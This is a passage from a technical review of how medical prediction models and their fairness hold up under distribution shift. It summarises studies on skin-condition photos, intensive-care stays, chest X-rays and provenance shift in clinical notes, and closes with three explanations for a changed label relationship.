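| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

Using all the features is therefore better as long as R keeps more than half of its original effect. The equation gives R a direct effect on Y, as it does X₁, so the simulation shows the value of stable features, whether or not they are causes.

Nastl and Hardt provide strong evidence that, on tables like these, using every feature works better than having experts carefully select causal ones. As they acknowledge, this does not refute the theory, because its assumptions probably fail in their data. Machlanski and colleagues give a credible reason for the failure, but they found it using plots that require labels from the target. An engineer without those labels would still have done best on these tasks by using every feature.

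The results are also consistent with WhyShift. Removing features does not necessarily help when P(Y|X) changes. If the change comes from a missing variable, removing features leaves out even more information. Adding English proficiency, by contrast, made the Californian model much more accurate in Puerto Rico. Nastl and Hardt mention that other research suggests causal methods are useful for predicting hospital mortality after a change of clinical information system. Such a change may abruptly alter the meaning of some recorded features.

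### Skin conditions and intensive care

A hospital also needs to know whether a model that is equally accurate across groups at one site will be so at another. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs taken at 17 sites in two US states. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. Accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups in the US data, and by 12.86 points in 1,843 cases from Colombia.

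To find out what had changed, they drew a causal diagram in which age and sex affect the skin condition, and all three affect the photographs. For each variable, they weighted the patients so that its direct causes had the same distribution in both countries, then compared weighted averages. The tests found differences at every stage:

- **Groups, P(G).** The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. The proportions of men and women were similar.
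- **Conditions in each group, P(Y|G).** The rates of three of the 27 categories differed.
- **Photographs for each condition and group, P(X|Y,G).** The model's outputs differed even after the weighting. Among older women with a common benign growth, for example, the median number of photographs per case was five in Colombia and three in the US.

A fixed P(X|Y,G) would have guaranteed that equalized odds carried over, so the last result removes that guarantee.

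The second study used records from a single American hospital. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 17,641 patients in general intensive care units to predict stays longer than three days, then tested it on 10,442 patients in cardiac units. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 to 2.7 points. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit, but the groups with better predictions changed. Patients aged 45 to 64 had worse predictions than others in the general units and better ones in the cardiac units.

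Age, sex, other illnesses and treatments differed between the units. The tests did not detect a change in how often patients who were alike in these respects had a long stay. This is weak evidence of stability, since the tests compared only averages. Schrouff and colleagues point to an unrecorded variable, the reason for admission, which influences nearly everything else in the data.

Making the model fairer in the general units made it less fair in the cardiac units. After an adjustment for equalized odds between age groups, the gaps were:

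| Gap between age groups | General units, before → after | Cardiac units, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (points) | 7 → 0.8 | 7 → 11.4 |
| Equalized odds | Not given → 0.00001 | 0.05 → 0.16 |

The adjustment fitted the general units almost perfectly, but the pattern it corrected did not exist in the cardiac units.

### Chest X-rays from several countries

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied fairness on a larger scale. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect three conditions or the absence of any finding, then tested them on five other collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in how often models made the error most likely to delay treatment, which is missing a disease or wrongly reporting a healthy chest.

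The models were trained to detect disease, but their features also contained a good deal of information about age, sex and race. Models whose features contained more information about a group also tended to be less fair to it, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the reported examples. This is consistent with demographic shortcuts but does not prove them, because a model can encode a patient's age without using it to predict disease.

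Methods such as group DRO and an adversarial network could close the fairness gaps in the Boston data with little loss of overall performance. However, the fairest models in Boston were often not the fairest elsewhere. For 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute, Yang and colleagues correlated the models' fairness gaps in Boston with those in the other collections. The correlation reached 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but it was negative for five combinations and positive but below 0.5 for three more. Overall diagnostic performance carried over to the other collections much more reliably.

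Yang and colleagues chose a separate decision threshold for each dataset, so differences in threshold could explain some of the changes in fairness even if P(X|Y,G) stayed the same. They found significant differences between datasets in P(Y), P(X), P(Y|G) and P(X|G) for most groups, but these results do not show whether P(X|Y,G) or P(Y|X) changed.

They also compared ways for a hospital to choose a model using only its own data. Across 42 combinations of dataset, diagnosis and attribute, choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap in the hospital's own data. Among training methods, DANN had the smallest average gap. DANN's adversary was trained to predict the patient's group, not the hospital, so this is evidence for removing group information but not for matching features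 across hospitals.

The reported p-values, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, make this result look more certain than it is. The test used cannot produce a value that small when comparing 42 cases with 42 others. The calculation seems to have treated 1,000 resamplings of the same cases as independent evidence.

### When the link between data source and label changes

Large datasets often combine records from several places, and a model may learn to recognise the place. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that searches clinical notes for mentions of drug abuse. One clinic contributes notes from patients selected because they are likely to use drugs, and another contributes ordinary notes. The model can then treat the first clinic's abbreviations as a sign of drug abuse. If that clinic later submits notes from all its patients, the model will overestimate drug abuse there.

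Tan and colleagues call this a provenance shift, a change in P(Y|data source) between training and use. It is a dependence shift in which G is the data source. The model may fail even if every clinic where it is used also appeared in the training data.

They tested 18 methods on three text datasets with real differences in source, but created the shift by resampling. In training, the label was positive for about 20% of texts from one source and 80% from the other. The target reversed these rates, keeping the overall label rate and the sizes of the sources equal. The table gives accuracy in the group where each method did worst:

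| Method | Drug abuse | Hospital mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| DANN | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Downsampling discards training examples until the label is equally common in both sources. With 500 texts from each source, it would keep 100 positive and 100 negative texts per source, or 400 of the 1,000. The source then no longer predicts the label, so the model is less likely to learn to distinguish the sources. Downsampling beat every invariance method on average, although accuracy on hospital mortality was still below 50%.

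Resampling by label and source leaves P(X|Y,G) unchanged, which favours methods that assume this. The experiment shows how a provenance shift can affect a model, but not how often such shifts occur in hospitals. Downsampling also requires a record of each training example's source, and enough positive and negative examples from every source.

### Three explanations for a changed P(Y|X)

When P(Y|X) differs between hospitals, there may be a variable missing from the data, the hospitals may label the same disease differently, or the process that causes the disease may have changed. All three can produce identical data. Suppose that 30% of patients with a certain scan have a recorded diagnosis at hospital A and 40% at hospital B:

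| Explanation | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted variable | 25% of these patients smoke | 50% smoke; the risk is 60% for smokers and 20% for others at both hospitals |
| Different labelling | Half are sick, and doctors record 60% of cases | Half are sick, and doctors record 80% of cases |
| Changed mechanism | 25% smoke; the risk is 60% for smokers and 20% for others | 25% smoke; the risk is 70% for smokers and 30% for others |

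No test that uses only scans, recorded diagnoses and the name of the hospital can distinguish these cases, however many patients it includes. But each has a different remedy. If smoking is the missing variable, the hospital should record it. If the doctors label differently, the engineer has to decide whose standard the model should follow. If the mechanism has changed, the model needs new labelled patients.

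The most direct way to test for an omitted variable is to measure it. If P(Y|X) changes but P(Y|X, smoking) does not, smoking accounts for the difference. Liu and colleagues' experiment with English proficiency comes closest to this design, but a variable that only identifies the region can produce a similar improvement. The intensive care records lacked the reason for admission, so Schrouff and colleagues could suggest that explanation but not test it.

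To check whether two hospitals label cases differently, the same experts can label cases from both without knowing where each came from, or both hospitals can use an objective test. For some tasks, different labelling is almost impossible. A taxi ride of 30 minutes is the same in New York and Bogotá, so the change there must come from traffic, roads or something else about the journeys. Accident severity is more of a judgement, and police or traffic services in two states might judge it differently.

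The medical studies are less informative on this point. Schrouff and colleagues' test can detect that a skin condition has a different rate in patients of the same age and sex, but not whether the difference comes from the disease or the labelling. In Yang and colleagues' data, the share of X-rays labelled "no finding" ranges from 10% in California to 54% in one collection from Maryland. This may be because the hospitals X-rayed different patients or extracted the labels differently.

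A changed mechanism is the hardest explanation to establish, because we infer it by ruling out the other two, and there could always be another unmeasured variable. A known event gives better evidence. For example, if P(Y|X) changes at one hospital after it introduces a vaccine, but not at a similar hospital without the vaccine, the vaccine is a likely cause, provided that patients and labelling stayed the same. Such cases may be rare in medical imaging. According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, it is still unclear when researchers can reliably identify stable mechanisms while imaging protocols, labelling practices and disease rates all change together.
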